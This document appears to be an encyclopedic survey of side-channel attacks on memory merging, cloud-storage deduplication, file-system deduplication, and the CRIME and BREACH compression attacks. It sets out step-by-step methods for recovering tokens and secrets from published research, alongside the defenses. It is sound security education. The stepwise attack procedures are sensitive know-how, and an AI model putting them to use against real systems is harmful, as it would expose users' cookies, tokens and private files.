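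Copying a page on every access would be very slow for pages in constant use, so VUsion estimates which pages are idle and applies the treatment only to those. Most of the savings from merging come from idle pages, such as cached files. VUSec's *VUsion* reports that the system added 2.7 percent to the running time of the SPEC 2006 benchmarks compared with ordinary Linux merging. With 16 virtual machines started from different Linux images, the deduplication rate fell by 1 percent. Merging saves memory but leaks through timing, so VUsion can hide the delay and keep nearly all the savings.

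Later measurements were less favorable for some programs. *Faking deduplication to prevent timing side-channel attacks on memory deduplication* (Lindemann, 2024) compared VUsion with a simpler design called FakeDD, using a system without merging as the baseline. FakeDD marks every stable page it scans as copy-on-write, even if the page has no duplicate, so that the first write to it is always slow. It saved almost the same amount of memory as ordinary merging.

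Ordinary merging reduced the performance of memcached, a program that keeps data in memory for fast access, by 3.4 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for VUsion and 15.3 percent for FakeDD. On a benchmark of memory reads, VUsion reduced performance by 11 percent and FakeDD had no effect, because only VUsion interrupts reads. Both designs slowed the Apache web server and file compression slightly less than ordinary merging did. FakeDD protects only against attacks that time writes, so Flush+Reload and Rowhammer remain possible.

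Some leaks involve neither a read nor a write. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-0564* describes one caused by Linux's limit on how many pages can share one physical copy, 256 by default. When more pages match, Linux creates another copy. The time to release a page depends on whether it merged with the victim's and whether Linux had to create extra copies, so an attacker can detect the victim's pages by timing the release of their own.

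Rafael Aquini argued in Red Hat's bug tracker that the flaw had "little practical application" because the attacker has to know the page's exact content in advance. Barresi and colleagues had already got around that requirement by testing every possible version of a page. Aquini also pointed out that an operator can defeat the attack by changing the sharing limit and the scanning speed, since the attacker would not know the new values.

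### Attacking a server over the network

Salts and security domains rely on the attacker's page and the victim's page being in different machines or processes. Martin Schwarzl, Erik Kraft, Moritz Lipp and Daniel Gruss showed in 2021 that an attack can work without this separation. Their attacker only sends web requests and runs no code on the victim's computer, not even JavaScript in a browser. The server puts the attacker's data in memory next to its own.

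The attack works as follows.

1. The attacker uploads a page of data that matches a page the server may already hold.
2. The attacker waits for the scanner to merge the two.
3. The attacker sends a request that makes the server overwrite the uploaded page.
4. If the pages had merged, the server has to copy the page first, so its response arrives slightly later.

In Schwarzl and colleagues' virtual machine, the copy added 7.2 microseconds to a write. Over a local network, the average difference in response time was 4.4 microseconds, which is easily lost in normal variation. Because each merge gives only one reading, they had one request overwrite several merged pages, which raised the difference to 22.9 microseconds for 16 pages. Over a local network, ten requests that each overwrote eight pages gave the right answer 95 percent of the time.

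They used memcached to hold the uploaded pages, because many websites run it. While waiting for the scanner, the attacker keeps requesting the item so that memcached does not discard it. These requests are safe because reading a merged page does not separate it. The attacker then has to update the item twice, because memcached writes the new version to a free slot and adds the old slot to the front of its list of free slots. The first update frees the slot that holds the merged page, and the second writes to that slot and triggers the copy.

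Schwarzl and colleagues first measured a covert channel through a server's merged pages. It carried 302.16 bytes an hour over a local network and 34.41 over the internet to a server 14 network hops away. These figures are the channel's capacity, which is higher than the rate at which an attacker could read unknown data.

In a second experiment, they uploaded pages from three versions of the standard C library to find out which one the server used. Over the internet, this took 166.51 seconds and was correct 90 percent of the time.

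Schwarzl and colleagues also broke kernel address randomization remotely, using the approach that Barresi and colleagues had used on Windows libraries. Linux can place its kernel at only 512 different positions, so the attacker uploads one version of a suitable kernel page for each. To cancel out variations in network delay, Schwarzl and colleagues put requests for two positions into a single packet, which the HTTP/2 protocol allows, and recorded which response came back first. Each response comes first about half the time if both positions are wrong, but the response for a correct position tends to come second. They discarded evenly matched pairs and paired up the remaining candidates again until they found the position. This took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on average and succeeded in 92 percent of the trials. They attacked a server program they had written for the test, which let them set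 the contents of whole pages directly.

The fourth experiment read unknown data from a MariaDB database. MariaDB's storage engine, InnoDB, packs records into 16-kilobyte blocks. If a record grows too large for the free space in its block, InnoDB may rebuild the block by writing its records one after another. An attacker with two records in the same block as the victim's can shorten one and lengthen the other by a byte, which moves the victim's record by one byte. This is the alignment probing of Dedup Est Machina, done through database updates. The attacker keeps the 256 test pages for each byte in memcached.

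Schwarzl and colleagues report that the attack leaks 1.5 bytes an hour over a local network. Their average of 5,644 seconds for four bytes works out to about 2.6 bytes an hour, so the figure is approximate. The attacker's records must also be in the same block as the victim's and in the right order, and another user's update can disrupt this arrangement by making InnoDB split or rebuild the block.

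All four results depended on a scanner that checked 100,000 pages every 200 milliseconds, a thousand times the Ubuntu default rate. The researchers then calculated how long the attacks would take at the default speed and at the speed used by a hosting provider with several hundred thousand websites.

| Attack | Fast scanner | Hosting provider's settings | Ubuntu default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert channel, internet | 34.41 bytes an hour | 20.62 bytes an hour | 0.59 bytes an hour |
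| C library version, internet | 166.51 seconds | 13 minutes | 3.36 hours |
| Kernel address, internet | 3 minutes 15 seconds | 18 minutes 25 seconds | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| Database record, local network | 1.5 bytes an hour | 0.07 bytes an hour | 0.018 bytes an hour |

At the hosting provider's settings, an attacker can still feasibly identify software and find the kernel's address. Reading a 16-byte value from the database would take more than nine days at those settings and about 37 days at Ubuntu's default, and the record would have to stay unchanged and in place throughout. The kernel attack matters more than its modest result suggests because it works remotely. Schwarzl and colleagues note that vendors often dismissed earlier local attacks on kernel randomization, arguing that randomization was only meant to stop remote attackers.

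### One process, many users

VMware's salt and the Windows security domain would not stop these attacks, because both matching pages belong to the same virtual machine or the same domain. ESXi still merges pages within a virtual machine by default, but Schwarzl and colleagues did not test ESXi. They tested Windows on a server in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the covert channel carried 26.64 bytes an hour when they forced the scanner to run constantly. At the normal interval of 15 minutes, it would carry 0.4 bytes an hour.

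Processes in a Windows security domain already control one another, so they learn nothing from merged pages that they could not find out anyway. But a server process also holds data for its users, who don't control it and don't trust one another. A boundary around the process separates it from other programs but leaves all of its users on the same side, so any user who can put data into the process and time its responses can test for data that belongs to the server or another user.

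Costi and colleagues showed this on Windows with a small server that stored whatever a client sent next to a secret. The server took 97 microseconds on average to respond after a normal write and 240 after a write to a merged page. The client recovered a six-byte secret in six scans. Both programs were written for the experiment and ran on the same computer, so the result confirms that the method works but gives little indication of how many real servers are vulnerable.

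The same problem affected Firefox. Browser makers had begun to run each website in its own process so that Windows would keep their memory pages apart. Firefox then used at most eight processes for web content, so a ninth tab had to share one. Costi and colleagues opened eight tabs that held identifiable data and a ninth under the attacker's control. From the ninth, they could determine which other tab shared its process. Firefox had also made its clock less precise to prevent such measurements, but they built their own clock from a thread that only counted. A normal write took about 334 counts and a write to a merged page about 5,414. Firefox 94 closed the gap by giving each site its own process.

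Linux developers have faced a similar question about who should decide which memory can be merged. In 2023 a patch on the Linux kernel mailing list let an administrator turn on merging for a process and all the processes it starts. The stated reason was that a single program has no information about what else is running on the machine, while the job scheduler, which assigns work to machines, can identify when all the jobs belong to one security domain. Linux 6.4 included the feature. Meta uses it for Instagram, and in figures presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference, about 74,000 physical pages replaced a further 2.1 million, saving some 8.6 gigabytes. A scheduler can identify all those processes as Meta's, but it has no record of which Instagram user's data is on each page. It therefore cannot rule out the kind of attack that Schwarzl and colleagues carried out, though this is not evidence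 of a leak.

VUsion does not have this weakness because it does not depend on knowing who owns a page. Schwarzl and colleagues ran their kernel attack against it over a local network, with 100 measurements for each of the 512 positions. The correct position stood out clearly on an ordinary kernel but not with VUsion. They reported that nobody intended to add VUsion to the standard Linux kernel, so an operator who wants its protection has to maintain a modified kernel.

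Merging only pages full of zeros would be simpler. Bosman and colleagues, cited by Schwarzl and colleagues, found that such pages made up 84 to 94 percent of all merged pages in Microsoft's Edge browser. Two cooperating parties could still signal to each other through those pages, but an outsider could no longer use merging to test for other content.

For developers who can't change the operating system, VUSec recommends handling untrusted data in a separate process with its own security domain, as Firefox now does for websites. If that isn't possible, it advises them to turn off merging for the whole program. A browser with a few dozen sites open can run a process for each, but a database that packs many customers' records into the same 16-kilobyte block would have to change how it stores data to separate them.

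## Cloud storage that skips uploads it already has

To find out whether two memory pages have merged, an attacker has to time writes and distinguish a delay of a few microseconds from noise. Online storage services once made the same kind of test far easier. When a customer began to upload a file that another customer had already stored, the server replied that it did not need the data, and the upload ended almost immediately.

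### Finding duplicates before or after the upload

Many customers store the same songs, installers and forms, and successive backups of the same computer are nearly identical. *Information Leakage in Encrypted Deduplication via Frequency Analysis* (2019) cites field studies in which deduplication saved 50 percent of the space in primary storage, which holds files in daily use, and up to 98 percent in backup storage.

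Client-side deduplication finds duplicates before the upload. Mulazzani, Schrittwieser and colleagues found in *Dark Clouds on the Horizon* (2011) that Dropbox did this in four steps.

1. The customer's software, the client, cut each file into chunks of up to four megabytes and computed the SHA-256 hash of each chunk.
2. It sent the hashes to the server.
3. The server looked them up among the hashes of all chunks that any customer had stored, and requested only the chunks it did not have.
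4. The client uploaded those, and the server linked all the file's chunks, old and new, to the customer's account.

In server-side deduplication, the client uploads every file in full and the server discards what it already has. This saves the provider as much disk space as skipping the upload would, but no network traffic. A customer who watches the connection sees the same amount of data go out whether or not anyone else has the file.

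Client-side deduplication produces much less traffic when the service already has a file. The digital-rights group EFF describes a test of Dropbox in which Ashkan Soltani measured network traffic with a packet sniffer. Uploading a new random file of 6.8 megabytes produced 7.4 megabytes of traffic, while uploading a 6.4-megabyte file that was already in a different account produced 16 kilobytes. In practice only identical data has the same SHA-256 hash, so one upload attempt gives a membership test with an advantage close to 1, without measuring time or averaging repeated attempts.

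### Filling in the blank in a bank letter

*Side Channels in Cloud Services* (Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg, 2010) describes how an outsider could use such a test. The simplest use is to try uploading a particular file to learn whether anyone has already stored it, though not who.

A second use recovers a short field that the attacker does not know from a document that is otherwise the same for everybody. Toorani (2017), in *Cryptography for Cloud Security*, gives the examples of lab results, tax returns, pay stubs, and bank letters that contain a password or PIN.

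Suppose a bank sends its new customers letters that differ only in the name, account number and four-digit code, and Bob saves his in a folder that the service backs up. Alice banks there too, so she has the wording, and she knows Bob's name and account number. She makes a version of Bob's letter for each of the 10,000 possible codes and offers them to the service one by one. The server requests the data for every wrong version but not for the right one, which it already has. On average she needs about 5,000 tries.

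If the letter is 100 kilobytes and Alice uploads every wrong version, she sends at most one gigabyte. *RARE* (Pooranian and Conti, 2018) points out that an attacker doesn't have to complete an upload, so a modified client can send the hash, read the reply and disconnect. Alice can then test all 10,000 versions by sending 320 kilobytes of hashes.

Disconnecting early also lets Alice repeat the test. As in a prompt cache, a probe that leaves a copy behind makes every later test for the same version come back positive. Alice would get one try at each code, and she would miss Bob's letter if he saved it a day later. If she sends only hashes, she can repeat the search every night until the letter turns up. Deleting a probe after uploading it might not remove the copy. Mulazzani and colleagues uploaded 55 files to Dropbox in October 2010 and deleted them right away, but the server could still supply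 all of them more than six months later. For the same reason, Bob could not have relied on deleting his letter to protect it.

Alice must get every other byte of the file right. If the bank's software records the letter's creation time to the second, and she knows only the day, the number of possible versions rises from 10,000 to 864 million, which would take ten days to try at 1,000 a second. Other documents have far fewer possible versions. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2017), in *Bandwidth-efficient Storage Services for Mitigating Side Channel Attack*, give the example of a company whose salaries are multiples of 1,000 between 5,000 and 15,000. A colleague who has the payroll form and Bob's employee number has only 11 versions to try.

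Many backup systems compare chunks of a file rather than the whole file, so an attacker has to match only the chunk that contains the secret. Chunks average about eight kilobytes in Zuo and colleagues' account. Guessing two four-digit codes takes at most 20,000 tries if they are in different chunks and up to 100 million if they share one.

Harnik and colleagues also described a covert channel. A firewall may stop malicious software from contacting its operator but still let the storage client on the same computer reach its server. The software can then save one of two agreed versions of a file, and the operator can test from outside the firewall which version the service has. This sends one bit, and longer messages take more files.

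### When a hash was enough to claim a file

Dropbox had a separate flaw in that its server recomputed the hashes of chunks it received, but accepted the client's hash without checking it for chunks it already had. Anyone who knew a chunk's hash could therefore claim to have the chunk, and the server would link it to their account and let them download it. *Proofs of Ownership in Remote Storage Systems* (Halevi, Harnik and colleagues, 2011) describes the general attack, in which a short piece of side information gives access to a potentially huge file.

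Mulazzani and colleagues carried out this attack on Dropbox. They replaced the client's hashing library with one that returned a hash of their choice, and the server treated the matching chunk as theirs. They also found that the server would send a chunk to any registered device that supplied its hash, even if the device's owner had never stored it. An intruder on a victim's computer could therefore steal a four-gigabyte file by copying about 32 kilobytes of hashes and using them to download the file from Dropbox.

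They used the second method to measure how often the service held popular files. They picked small files, such as subtitles and descriptions, that accompanied 107 of the most popular downloads on a file-sharing site, and computed 368 hashes. Dropbox already had the data for 356 of them. The result does not show how many customers had stored each file, since one customer's copy would be enough for a match. Dropbox closed the direct download route in late April 2011. According to Techdirt's *Dropbox Tries To Kill Off Open Source Project With DMCA Takedown*, a tool called Dropship used the deduplication trick around the same time, and Dropbox tried to have it removed.

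Halevi and colleagues' fix is a proof of ownership, in which the client must show that it holds the file itself. In one version, the server builds a Merkle tree by cutting the file into blocks, hashing each block, and repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The server needs to keep only that hash at hand. When a client claims the file, the server picks some blocks at random. The client returns those blocks with the neighboring hashes on the path to the top of the tree, and the server checks that they lead to the hash it kept.

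A client missing a tenth of the blocks passes 100 such challenges about once in 38,000 attempts. A client missing a single block would usually pass, so Halevi and colleagues also use encodings that can spread each part of the file over many blocks, which makes a small gap detectable. They report only a small overhead compared with the unprotected method.

Proofs of ownership stop people from stealing a file using only its hash, but they don't protect Bob's letter. When Alice guesses the right code, she has every byte of the file, so she passes the proof. She also learns that the server has the file when it asks for a proof instead of an upload.

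### A secret number of copies

Harnik and colleagues proposed that the server accept several full copies of each file before it starts to skip uploads. A fixed number does not work, because Alice can upload a candidate file repeatedly, from several accounts if need be, and count the uploads before one is skipped. If the server always accepts five copies, her sixth upload will be the first one skipped if nobody else has the file, and her fifth if Bob has it.

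The number therefore has to be random and secret. In Harnik and colleagues' scheme, as Zuo and colleagues describe it, the server picks a threshold t for each file, with every value from 2 to d equally likely. Alice sees t full uploads before the first skip if nobody else has stored the file, and t − 1 if Bob has. Since she doesn't know t, any result from 2 to d − 1 is equally likely in both cases and tells her nothing. Two results do settle the matter. A skip after one upload means that Bob has the file, and d full uploads mean that he does not. Each has probability

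1 / (d − 1).

With d = 21, the leak is 5 percent. To look for Bob's code, Alice uploads each of the 10,000 letters once and then offers each one again. On the second offer, the server never skips a wrong letter, and it skips the right one with a probability of 5 percent. If it doesn't skip the right one, she learns almost nothing, even if she keeps uploading. Bob may find that risk acceptable, but anyone who repeated the search for 100,000 customers with such letters could learn about 5,000 codes.

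A file's threshold must stay the same across requests, or Alice could repeat the test until she got a lucky draw. According to an online summary of *Side Channels in Cloud Services, the Case of Deduplication in Cloud Storage*, the server can compute the threshold from the file's contents and a secret key, which keeps it constant without a stored list of thresholds.

Pooranian and Conti object that the scheme protects only files with few copies. Once the number of copies passes the threshold, the server skips every later upload, which reveals that the file exists. This matters little for a hit song, but if 25 colleagues have saved a confidential memo, an attacker can test for it as easily as before.

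### The least that hiding can cost

Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Side channels in deduplication*, asked whether a better way of choosing thresholds could leak less for the same bandwidth. They describe a strategy by its probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, where pᵢ is the chance that the server requests a file i times before it starts to skip. A service with no defense has p₁ = 1. Two numbers summarize a strategy, with p₀ set to 0:

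E = Σ i × pᵢ, the average number of full uploads, and

Δ = ½ Σ |pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁|, summed from i = 0, the leak.

The definition of Δ comes from a game. An attacker names a file, and a referee secretly tosses a coin to decide whether the server already has one copy. The attacker then offers the file as often as they like, watches the replies and guesses how the coin landed. One earlier copy means one fewer request, which shifts the list of probabilities one place to the left. Δ is the distance between the original and shifted lists, and it equals the greatest advantage any test can have.

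If the server picks each threshold from 1 to B with equal probability, then E is (B + 1)/2 and Δ is 1/B. Armknecht and colleagues proved that no other strategy has a smaller product E × Δ. According to Toorani, a coauthor, the proof first rearranges the probabilities so that they never rise from one threshold to the next, which increases neither E nor Δ, and then evens them out, which does not increase the product. His slides give the minimum as 1 + 1/B, but it is half that under the definition of Δ above.

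There is also a shorter way to see the limit. The list of probabilities starts at 0, climbs to its largest value and eventually returns to 0, so its changes add up to at least twice the largest value. Δ is therefore at least as large as the largest probability. To keep the average threshold low without giving any threshold a probability above Δ, the server should give 1, 2, 3 and so on a probability of exactly Δ each, until the total reaches 1. That takes 1/Δ thresholds, and so

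E ≥ ½ (1/Δ + 1).

| Leak (Δ) | Fewest full uploads on average (E) |
|---|---|
| 100 percent (no defense) | 1 |
| 50 percent | 1.5 |
| 10 percent | 5.5 |
| 5 percent | 10.5 |
| 1 percent | 50.5 |
| 0.1 percent | 500.5 |

For small leaks, halving the leak doubles the uploads. The range that Harnik and colleagues use, from 2 to d, comes close to the limit. With d = 21, it averages 11.5 uploads per file for a leak of 5 percent. A range from 1 to 20 would save one upload per file for the same leak.

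This matters less when more customers share a file. If 10,000 customers store a song, 50 full uploads are half a percent of what the service would receive without deduplication. If only two customers have a file, a service with a 1 percent leak skips the second upload just 1 percent of the time and loses nearly all the savings. Zuo and colleagues found that the scheme had high bandwidth overhead on real collections of files.

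### Mixing in extra data

Random thresholds make customers upload whole files that the server doesn't need. Zuo and colleagues tried to get similar protection by adding only a few chunks to the upload. In a system that compares chunks, Alice uploads nothing if her version of Bob's letter is right, and one chunk, the one containing the code, if it is wrong. The server could hide this difference by always requesting at least one chunk, but Alice can defeat any such fixed rule. She appends a chunk of random bytes, which the server cannot already have, to every version. She then uploads one chunk for the right version and two for each wrong one.

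Zuo and colleagues therefore have the client send a random number of redundant chunks, with each number from 0 to k − 1 equally likely. The client then sends 0 to k − 1 chunks for the right version and 1 to k for a wrong one. As with thresholds, only the two extreme results are conclusive, and each has probability 1/k. To limit the leak to 1 percent, the client sends about 50 extra chunks, or 400 kilobytes, on average. For Soltani's 6.4-megabyte file, the threshold scheme would need about 50 full uploads, or 320 megabytes, before the first skip.

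The saving depends on the secret changing only one chunk. If it changes five, the leak is five times as large. Using a new random number for every request would also leak more, because an attacker could abandon each upload, repeat the request and average the results.

RARE, Pooranian and Conti's design, randomizes the server's reply instead. The client asks about two chunks at a time. If the server has neither, it requests both. If it has at least one, it requests either both chunks or their bitwise exclusive-or, with equal probability. The server can recover either chunk from the exclusive-or if it has the other. To stop an attacker from repeating a query until the random choice changes, the server stops deduplicating any chunk that a client asked about and then failed to upload.

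That rule seems to let an attacker test for a candidate chunk by pairing it with fresh random bytes that nobody has stored. The server requests the combination half the time if it has the candidate and never otherwise, so a single test has an advantage of 0.5. The client also always sends at least one chunk out of two, so the design can save at most half the bandwidth.

Mozy, a backup service, used a simpler rule and deduplicated only files above a certain size, assuming that large files are films and music and that sensitive documents are small. This protects Bob's letter completely and uses little extra bandwidth. An attacker can still test whether a large file is already stored, and a covert channel can use large files.

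### Keys made from the content

Customers could also encrypt their files before uploading them. If each customer uses a personal key, identical files encrypt to different data, and the server finds no duplicates between accounts. This stops the leak, but the service no longer saves storage and bandwidth by deduplicating across accounts.

Convergent encryption, which Douceur and colleagues proposed in 2002, was meant to keep files secret while still saving storage. The client computes the key by hashing the file, so two customers with the same file get the same key and the same encrypted data. The server can drop the duplicate without being able to read it, and each customer keeps a copy of the key, encrypted so only they can open it.

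Alice's test still works under this method, because identical files still match. The storage provider, or anyone else who obtains the encrypted data, can also guess the letter without sending any requests, by encrypting each of the 10,000 possible letters under its own hash and comparing the results with the stored data. Toorani notes that no scheme of this kind can keep predictable messages private. *Information Leakage in Encrypted Deduplication via Frequency Analysis* shows that even when messages are unpredictable, an observer can infer information from how often each encrypted chunk recurs.

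Drew Perttula found the guessing attack on convergent encryption in 2008, two years before Harnik and colleagues' paper. In *Drew Perttula and Attacks on Convergent Encryption*, Wilcox-O'Hearn (2008) documented it for Tahoe-LAFS, an open-source system that stores encrypted files on a group of servers, and proposed a defense that reduces the space savings. He warned that neither a program nor an untrained user can predict which files are vulnerable.

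Tahoe-LAFS adopted the defense. According to its *File Encoding* documentation, the client hashes a fixed tag, the encoding settings, a "convergence secret" and the file's contents together, and uses part of the result as the encryption key. By default, each client generates its own random secret when it first starts. Alice's and Bob's clients have different secrets, so even a correct guess at the letter produces a different key and different encrypted data, and nothing matches.

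The convergence secret does the same job as VMware's salt. Tahoe-LAFS's *The Convergence Secret* explains that people can share storage by copying the secret from one client to another, and it calls the resulting group a "deduplication domain". Any member can check whether another member has a certain file, such as a banned book, or search for the account number and balance in a bank document.

Every member of a Tahoe-LAFS group has a copy of the secret, whereas a VMware tenant never sees the salt. One leaked copy of the secret exposes every file the group uploaded with it. Switching to a new secret protects only later uploads, and these no longer match the old ones, so storing everything again takes twice the space.

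*convergent encryption reconsidered*, a message on the project's mailing list, advises users to leave out the secret only if they don't mind revealing that they have the file and would bet that the attacker can't compute enough guesses to cover its unknown part. DupLESS (2013) instead adds a separate server that helps clients derive keys without learning the files' contents. Outsiders then cannot test guesses on their own computers, because each guess needs that server's help.

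### Comparing only after the upload

*CDStore* (Li, Qin and Lee, 2015), which stores an organization's backups across several cloud providers, uses both client-side and server-side deduplication. Before an upload, the client checks only whether the same user has already stored the data. After the upload, the server looks for duplicates among all users and keeps one copy. What Alice's client sends therefore depends only on her own files, not on Bob's letter. The server also computes its own hashes for the comparison between users, so a stolen hash gives no access to anyone's data.

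The drawback is that each user has to upload a common file once, even if a thousand colleagues already have. For backups this adds little extra uploading, because most duplicates come from earlier backups of the same machine.

Commercial services also moved away from deduplicating files across accounts. In July 2011, the blog post *dropbox data format deduplication* reported that a friend's upload of the same file to a different Dropbox account went through almost instantly. In *A Quantitative and Comparative Study of Network-Level Efficiency* (2019), Z. Li and colleagues uploaded a file from one account and then from another on eight services, measured the traffic, and found that Dropbox no longer deduplicated across accounts.

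| Service | Skips repeats within one account | Skips files from other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | Yes, in 4-megabyte chunks | No |
| iCloud Drive | Yes, in chunks under 128 kilobytes | No |
| Seafile | Yes, in 8-megabyte chunks | No |
| SugarSync | Yes, whole files | Yes, whole files |
| Baidu Netdisk | Yes, whole files | Yes, whole files |
| OneDrive, Google Drive, Box | No | No |

Z. Li and colleagues, who specialize in network efficiency, guessed that privacy and security concerns explained the change, which they considered a missed opportunity. SugarSync and Baidu Netdisk still met the main condition for the bank-letter attack, though the tests did not cover whether either service treated small files differently. Researchers have continued to design safer client-side schemes. The publisher's page for *Side Channels in Deduplication* (2017), the conference version of Armknecht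 and colleagues' paper, lists follow-up work as recent as 2024.

Server-side deduplication doesn't reduce upload traffic, so traffic doesn't reveal duplicates, but the server still does less work for a duplicate, which can cause a measurable difference in timing. Bacs, Musaev and colleagues demonstrated this in *DUPEFS* (2022) on ZFS and Btrfs, two file systems that can deduplicate data as they write it to disk. When a program fills a 128-kilobyte record, ZFS hashes it and looks up the hash in a table. If the record is new, ZFS writes it to disk. Otherwise, it only adds a reference to the existing copy, which is faster.

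The delay is harder to measure than in merged memory, because file systems hold writes in memory before sending them to disk and because a record is 32 times the size of a memory page. Bacs and colleagues handled the record size with alignment probing, as in Dedup Est Machina, which left only a byte or so of each record unknown. To make the delay measurable over a network, they had the server write many slightly different records containing the secret, then a corresponding guess for each, so that one correct guess saved many disk writes at once.

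Bacs and colleagues targeted the log of an nginx web server on ZFS with hard disks. A hidden part of the attacker's web page made the victim's browser send requests that included a 22-character access token, which nginx copied into its log each time. The attack read about 1.5 bytes of the token an hour over a local network and about one byte an hour over the internet, so reading the whole token would take roughly 15 or 22 hours. These rates were measured during the server's quiet hours. Bacs and colleagues propose making file operations take about the same time whether or not the data already exists, which would keep the space savings.

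They describe deduplication in file systems as common. The security blog mjg59 points out that it is off by default in ZFS and that Btrfs users must start it themselves, so the attack affects only servers whose administrators chose to use it.

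## Compression before encryption: the CRIME and BREACH attacks

Deduplication removes duplicate copies of whole files, records or memory pages. Compression removes much shorter repeats, down to three characters, within a single message. Most large websites compress their pages before encrypting them, so the length of an encrypted page depends on how repetitive its text is. In 2012 and 2013, the CRIME and BREACH attacks used such lengths to read login cookies and security tokens from encrypted connections.

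### What encryption leaves visible

Websites encrypt their traffic with the TLS protocol. An eavesdropper who intercepts a message can't read it but can still count its bytes. A stream cipher encrypts text byte by byte, so the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed overhead. A block cipher encrypts a group of bytes at a time, commonly 16, and often rounds the length up to the next full block. Cryptographers accept this leak, and their standard definition of secure encryption requires that an eavesdropper learn nothing about a message except its length.

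The length of ordinary text reveals little about its wording. Two bank letters that differ only in a four-digit code are equally long, but their compressed versions may differ in length. Systems that both compress and encrypt data have to compress it first, because encrypted data has no repeats left to remove.

Most web servers compress with DEFLATE, the format that gzip also uses. *Debreach* (Paulsen, Sung and colleagues, 2019) reports that 70 percent of the top million websites use it and that it shrinks web text by up to 70 to 80 percent. DEFLATE works in two stages.

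The first stage, LZ77, replaces a repeated string with a reference to the earlier copy. In Paulsen and colleagues' example, "Bob is great, Bob is cool", the second "Bob is " becomes the pair (14, 7), an instruction to go back 14 characters and copy seven. The repeated string must have at least three characters, and the earlier copy must lie within the previous 32 kilobytes.

The second stage, Huffman coding, gives frequent characters shorter codes. In "she sells seashells", the letters s, e and l take two bits each, h takes three, and a and the space take four. The phrase takes 46 bits, compared with 152 at the usual eight bits per character, although the compressor also has to send the list of codes.

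The output length of both stages, LZ77 and Huffman coding, depends on the content. LZ77 is more useful to an attacker because the space it saves shows that two pieces of text are the same. Huffman coding reflects only how common each character is, and it mostly makes the attack harder.

### Guessing a secret by the length of a message

Suppose a message contains the line "SSN: 123456789", and an attacker can add text to it before the system compresses it. If they add "SSN: 1234", LZ77 replaces the whole addition with one reference. If they add "SSN: 1235", the reference covers everything except the 5, which the compressor has to encode separately. The second message is about one byte longer, and encryption does not hide the difference.

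The cryptographer John Kelsey outlined the general attack in a September 2001 post to a cryptography mailing list, *Compression side channel*, and published it in *Compression and Information Leakage of Plaintext* (2002). In his experiments, an attacker could choose text that the sender would combine with a secret PIN, and could see the length of each encrypted message. With a few thousand chosen texts, he extracted random PINs of 16 and 32 digits.

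Kelsey searched for the PIN by inserting possible four-digit sequences, ranking them by how well the message compressed, and piecing together likely sequences that overlapped, rather than building it up from the first digit. The correct PIN was among his top 20 candidates 60 to 70 percent of the time. He also described "string testing", a membership test on a single message in which an attacker who already suspects a long string adds it to the message and checks how well it compresses.

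In the 2001 post, Kelsey wrote that most of the attacks he was considering were "basically out in academic-land". The first practical attack on the web came 11 years later.

### CRIME and the login cookie

Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong presented CRIME at the ekoparty security conference in September 2012. The attack targeted the cookie that a website gives a browser after a user logs in. The browser sends this cookie with every later request to the site, and anyone who has it can act as the user.

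Browsers do not let a script from one website read another site's cookies or pages, but they do let it send requests to that site, and they attach the site's cookie automatically. Each request therefore contains both the attacker's chosen address and the secret cookie. If the browser compresses the request before encrypting it, LZ77 looks for strings that appear in both.

*A Perfect CRIME?*, by Be'ery and Shulman, describes one step of the attack on a cookie named sessionid whose value begins with d. The attacker's script makes the browser request an address that contains "sessionid=a", then one with "sessionid=b", and so on. LZ77 removes the repeated "sessionid=" from each request. When the guess is d, it removes that letter too, which usually makes the request shorter. The attacker keeps the d and moves on to the second character.

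The script cannot measure the length of the encrypted requests, so the attacker also has to watch the victim's network traffic, for instance from the same wireless network. The attack also requires the victim's browser to compress its requests. This was uncommon even in 2012, because only an optional feature of TLS and a new protocol called SPDY compressed them. Browser makers ended the attack by turning this compression off.

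### BREACH and the pages that servers send back

Request compression was rare, but response compression was not. Rizzo and Duong had already pointed out that responses might be vulnerable too. *BREACH* (Gluck, Harris and Prado, 2013) demonstrated the attack on responses, which servers compress separately from TLS. The attack works with any version of TLS, and a page is vulnerable if it meets three conditions.

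- The server compresses the page.
- The page repeats something from the request, such as a search term or the address itself.
- The page contains a secret that stays the same from one request to the next.

The attack is also easier if the rest of the page hardly changes between requests. As in CRIME, the attacker must be able to see the length of the victim's encrypted traffic and make the victim's browser send requests. They can trigger these requests by luring the victim to a page with invisible frames that load the target site, or by inserting such frames into any unencrypted page the victim visits.

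Gluck and colleagues demonstrated the attack by recovering a random token, called a canary, from Outlook Web Access, Microsoft's webmail. The webmail put this token into its pages and their links to stop other websites from sending forged commands through a logged-in user's browser.

1. The attacker's page makes the victim's browser request the form for writing a new message, with "canary=a" added at the end of the address.
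2. The server copies the address into the page. Further down, the page contains a log-off link with "canary=" followed by the real token, which in the published example begins with d634.
3. The server compresses and encrypts the page, and the attacker notes its length as it passes over the network.
4. The attacker repeats this for the other 15 hexadecimal characters. With "canary=d", the repeated string grows from seven characters to eight, so the page should be slightly shorter.
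5. The attacker keeps the d and tries "canary=d0", "canary=d1" and so on.

The token has 32 hexadecimal characters, so this takes at most 512 guesses, the figure for a match unit of one character.

Huffman coding complicates step 4. Common characters get short codes, so a wrong guess that is common on the page can shorten the output as much as a longer match would. Rizzo and Duong solved this in CRIME with what they called the two-tries method, which BREACH also uses. The attacker tests each guess with two requests. One puts the guess directly after "canary=", followed by padding such as {}, which cannot occur in the token. The other puts the padding before the guess. Both requests contain the same characters, so Huffman coding treats them almost identically, but only the first can lengthen the match. Gluck and colleagues illustrate the method with these sizes.

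| Text in the request | Size of the response |
|---|---|
| canary=a{} | 99 |
| canary={}a | 100 |
| canary=b{} | 98 |
| canary={}b | 98 |

The right guess is a, because its response shrinks when the a comes directly after "canary=". An attacker who picked the smallest response would wrongly choose b, but the response for b has the same size wherever the b stands, so b is just a common character.

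The attack recovered the whole token about 95 percent of the time, often in under 30 seconds. Two tries for each of 512 guesses would take 1,024 requests, but the attack needed thousands, some of them to correct errors. Sometimes two characters both look right, and the attacker follows both until one fails. When no character looks right, changing the amount of padding can help, though not always, and Gluck and colleagues admitted that they did not fully understand why.

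Repetition within the secret can also mislead the attacker. If the token is ABCAB123 and the attacker has recovered ABCAB, guessing C next looks right because ABC then repeats within the guess itself. Gluck and colleagues therefore discarded guesses that compressed unusually well on their own.

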